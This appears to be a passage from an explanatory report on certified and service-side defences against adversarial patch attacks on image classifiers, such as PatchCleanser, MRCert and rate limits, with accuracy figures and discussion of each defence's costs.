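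Suppose the image shows a stop sign and the attacker has put a patch on pixels 1 and 2, which only A hides completely. In the first round, PatchCleanser classifies the image four times, with one cover each time. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Here they don't, so it takes every cover whose label differs from the most common one and adds each of the four covers in turn:

| First cover | Label | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Adding D |
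|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| B | yield | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| C | yield | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| D | 80 | stop | 80 | 80 | 80 |

"Yield" is the most common label, so PatchCleanser tests A and D, which gave different labels. A already hides the patch, so adding another cover doesn't change the label. All four labels are "stop", so PatchCleanser returns "stop". It would reject D's label, "80", because adding A hides the patch and changes the label.

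The guarantee depends on one condition, which researchers check on the clean image: the classifier must give the correct label with every possible pair of covers. A pair can be the same cover twice, so the condition includes single covers. If it holds, PatchCleanser returns the correct label whatever the patch contains. It can return a label in only three ways:

1. All labels agree in the first round. At least one cover hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the shared label is correct.
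2. One of the differing labels survives every added cover. One of the added covers hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the surviving label is correct.
3. No differing label survives, and PatchCleanser returns the most common one. If that label were wrong, the cover that hides the patch would have given a differing label, the correct one. It would have survived the second round, so PatchCleanser would already have returned it.

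The proof does not depend on how the attacker found the patch, so it holds even if the attacker can read the network's weights, knows exactly how the defence works and can send any number of queries.

### What the guarantee covers, and what it costs

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Its certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, meaning that no such patch can produce a wrong label for at least that share of the test photographs. The defence classified another 21.8% correctly without a patch but couldn't guarantee their labels against one, and some of these may still be safe.

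Certified accuracy falls slowly as the patch grows, from 66.4% for a patch covering 1% of the image to 59.0% for 3%, 46.1% for 8% (64 x 64 pixels) and 20.5% for 25% (112 x 112 pixels).

Patches that aren't a single square are harder to defend against. On 500 photographs, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of up to that area. It was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each.

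Defending against more patches also takes much more computation. For two patches, the classifier has to be correct with every combination of up to four covers. With 36 covers, there are 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. Defending against 20 separate strokes in this way would hide much of the picture. PatchCleanser's guarantee for one patch therefore doesn't extend to STROKE, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test STROKE against PatchCleanser.

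PatchCleanser slows classification for honest users too. The standard version uses 36 covers, so the model runs at least 36 times for each image. This took 672 milliseconds on average, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. A faster version with fewer, larger covers took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3% because larger covers hide more of the object and the classifier makes more mistakes. Even in the standard version, each cover measures 64 x 64 pixels for a 32 x 32 patch, and a pair can hide 16% of the image.

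The operator pays for an attacker's queries too. An attack with 500 queries would take at least 18,000 model runs on the operator's computers.

### Why traffic signs are harder

Hiding 16% of a photograph of a dog usually leaves enough of the dog to recognise, but hiding 16% of a traffic sign may remove the only part that distinguishes it from other signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to the 43 classes of German traffic signs. The attacker could place one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, or 5 x 5 pixels on a 32 x 32 picture.

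With ordinary networks, PatchCleanser certified almost no images. On a small convolutional network, a single cover near the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but each of the four central covers caused errors on 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike when the digits are hidden.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with random pairs of the same covers, choosing central covers more often. The defence itself stayed the same, so its proof still applied. They also tested real patches, made with white-box access to the undefended network:

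| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional | ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| small convolutional | with covers | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | with covers | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

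With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under attack because the networks misclassified many of the covered images, but after training with covers, it improved accuracy. The attack was fairly weak because it used random positions and didn't account for the defence, so an attacker who adapts to the defence could probably do more damage. The certified figures don't depend on the strength of the attack.

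Even 60% certified accuracy gives no protection against GRAPHITE's typical masks, which in the low-query version still cover about four times the area of Saxena and colleagues' patch. Any defence can also fail if a patch completely replaces the first digit of a speed-limit sign, because the rest of the picture may not show whether that digit was a 3 or an 8.

### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

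PatchCleanser's certificate comes from test images whose correct labels are known, so the operator can't tell whether the guarantee applies to a new image. Checking every pair of covers on the new image doesn't solve this, because hiding a working patch changes the label, so an image with one always fails the check.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with combinations of up to four covers. It checks whether an image appears to have no harmful patch, one, or more than one, and applies a different test in each case. It can then guarantee its answer even when the image it receives contains a patch, as long as no image contains more than one to begin with.

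The table compares, on ImageNet, MRCert and PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The last column shows how often the defence can guarantee both the correct label and a valid certificate on every patched version of an image.

| Defence | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 x 16 (0.5%) | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
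| MRCert | 16 x 16 (0.5%) | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 x 32 (2%) | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 x 32 (2%) | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The last column uses the same condition that PatchCURE would have to meet to withstand two patches, so 38.7% and 15.6% are also certified accuracies against two patches of those sizes. Both are lower than PatchCleanser's older result of 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, although that result came from a different network and only 500 images. PatchCURE couldn't certify any images against two patches of 48 x 48 pixels.

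Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 photographs with real 32 x 32 patches, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. MRCert recovered the correct label on 49.0% of the photographs and certified its answer on 24.8%. PatchCURE recovered the correct label on 62.2% but couldn't certify any of those answers.

The highest figure for a single patch, 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, is much less convincing. It comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses only one round of covers, arranged so that exactly six hide any given patch. If the covered images get different labels, the defence returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if no label does.

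This rule doesn't seem to support a guarantee, which has to hold for every possible patch. By the paper's formula, the settings for a 2% patch need 1,176 covers. If six covered images are classified as "stop" and the other 1,170 as "yield", the defence correctly returns "stop". But if a seventh is classified as "stop", no label appears exactly six times, and the defence returns "yield". This could easily happen, since many of the covers hide all but a thin strip of the patch.

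The 75.5% is also slightly higher than the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for a defence with an easier task, which is only to raise an alarm during an attack. Lyu and colleagues may therefore have measured something closer to that easier task. Their single round also takes 1,176 model runs, more than PatchCleanser's maximum of 666.

Other researchers are extending certificates to new tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts them to classifiers that give each image several labels.

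### Returning only labels

A service can also restrict what an attacker learns. This can make working patches harder to find, but it doesn't remove any of them.

The simplest defence is to hide the model's confidence scores. This made Ilyas and colleagues' faint-noise attacks take more than 200 times as many queries, but patch attackers can avoid most of that increase by covering more of the image, as DevoPatch does. For attacks that change scattered pixels, hiding the scores roughly tripled the number of queries.

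Hiding the classifier's scores also makes it less useful to honest users, such as customers who use the scores to find uncertain images and send them to a person for checking.

### Rate limits and prices

Suppose a service limits each account to 100 images a day. A 500-query attack would take five days, and the full version of GRAPHITE, which needs 126,000 queries, would take almost three and a half years. An attacker with ten accounts could split some searches between them and finish ten times faster. The limit would also make an honest customer with 10,000 photographs wait 100 days.

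Higher prices would also affect legitimate customers. To make STROKE's average of 796 queries on ResNet-50 cost $100, a service would have to charge about 12.6 cents per image, 84 times Google Cloud's price. A customer with 100,000 pictures to label would then pay about $12,600 instead of $150.

A limit on queries about the same picture would affect honest users much less, since few of them need hundreds of labels for one photograph. Judging by published query counts, stopping each Patch-RS search on ResNet-50 at the median of 438 queries would have reduced the success rate from 79.5% to about 50%. Against an attack that changes 150 scattered pixels on VGG, a limit of 25 queries would still have left about half of the images vulnerable. An attacker who knew the limit might do better than these figures suggest by planning a shorter search.

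### Random noise

Adding random noise to the scores makes it harder to tell whether an edit helped. Suppose an edit raises the target class's confidence by 0.01, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every answer. Comparing one noisy answer before the edit with one after it gives the right conclusion only 56% of the time. With fresh noise on every answer, the attacker would have to average 200 answers for each version of the image to be right 98% of the time. A search that did this at every step would need 200 times as many queries.

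The noise would harm real searches less than that, because a search can still succeed after some wrong decisions, and large improvements are still easy to detect. For example, when an edit raises the confidence by 0.2, a single comparison correctly shows an improvement more than 99% of the time.

If the noise can't change the top label, honest users get the same labels with less accurate scores, and hard-label attacks are unaffected. If it can, it disturbs those attacks too, but honest users get some wrong labels, mostly on images where two classes have similar scores.

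### Detecting similar queries

To limit queries about the same picture, a service has to recognise slightly altered copies of it, which patch searches produce in large numbers. Two images from a search with a 20 x 20 patch differ in at most 800 of 50,176 pixels, so at least 98.4% of their pixels are identical. A service can store a compact fingerprint of each recent image, compare each new image's fingerprint with the stored ones, and block an account that sends too many near-copies.

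Some honest users also send near-copies, such as frames from a fixed camera or several edits of the same photograph. A strict threshold would block these users, but loosening it would give attackers more queries. The service also has to store and search its users' recent images, or at least their fingerprints.

Attackers who know about this kind of detection have adapted to it and weakened it. A detector that catches existing attacks makes them harder to carry out, but unlike a certificate, it doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

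Detection also needs several similar images to work. In Giulivi and colleagues' test on traffic signs, scratch attacks needed a median of only six queries. An attacker who prepares a patch on an identical copy of the model may need just one query, which leaves the detector with nothing to compare it to. PatchCleanser's guarantee would still hold against that query if the patch was no larger than the size the defence was built for and the image was one it could certify.
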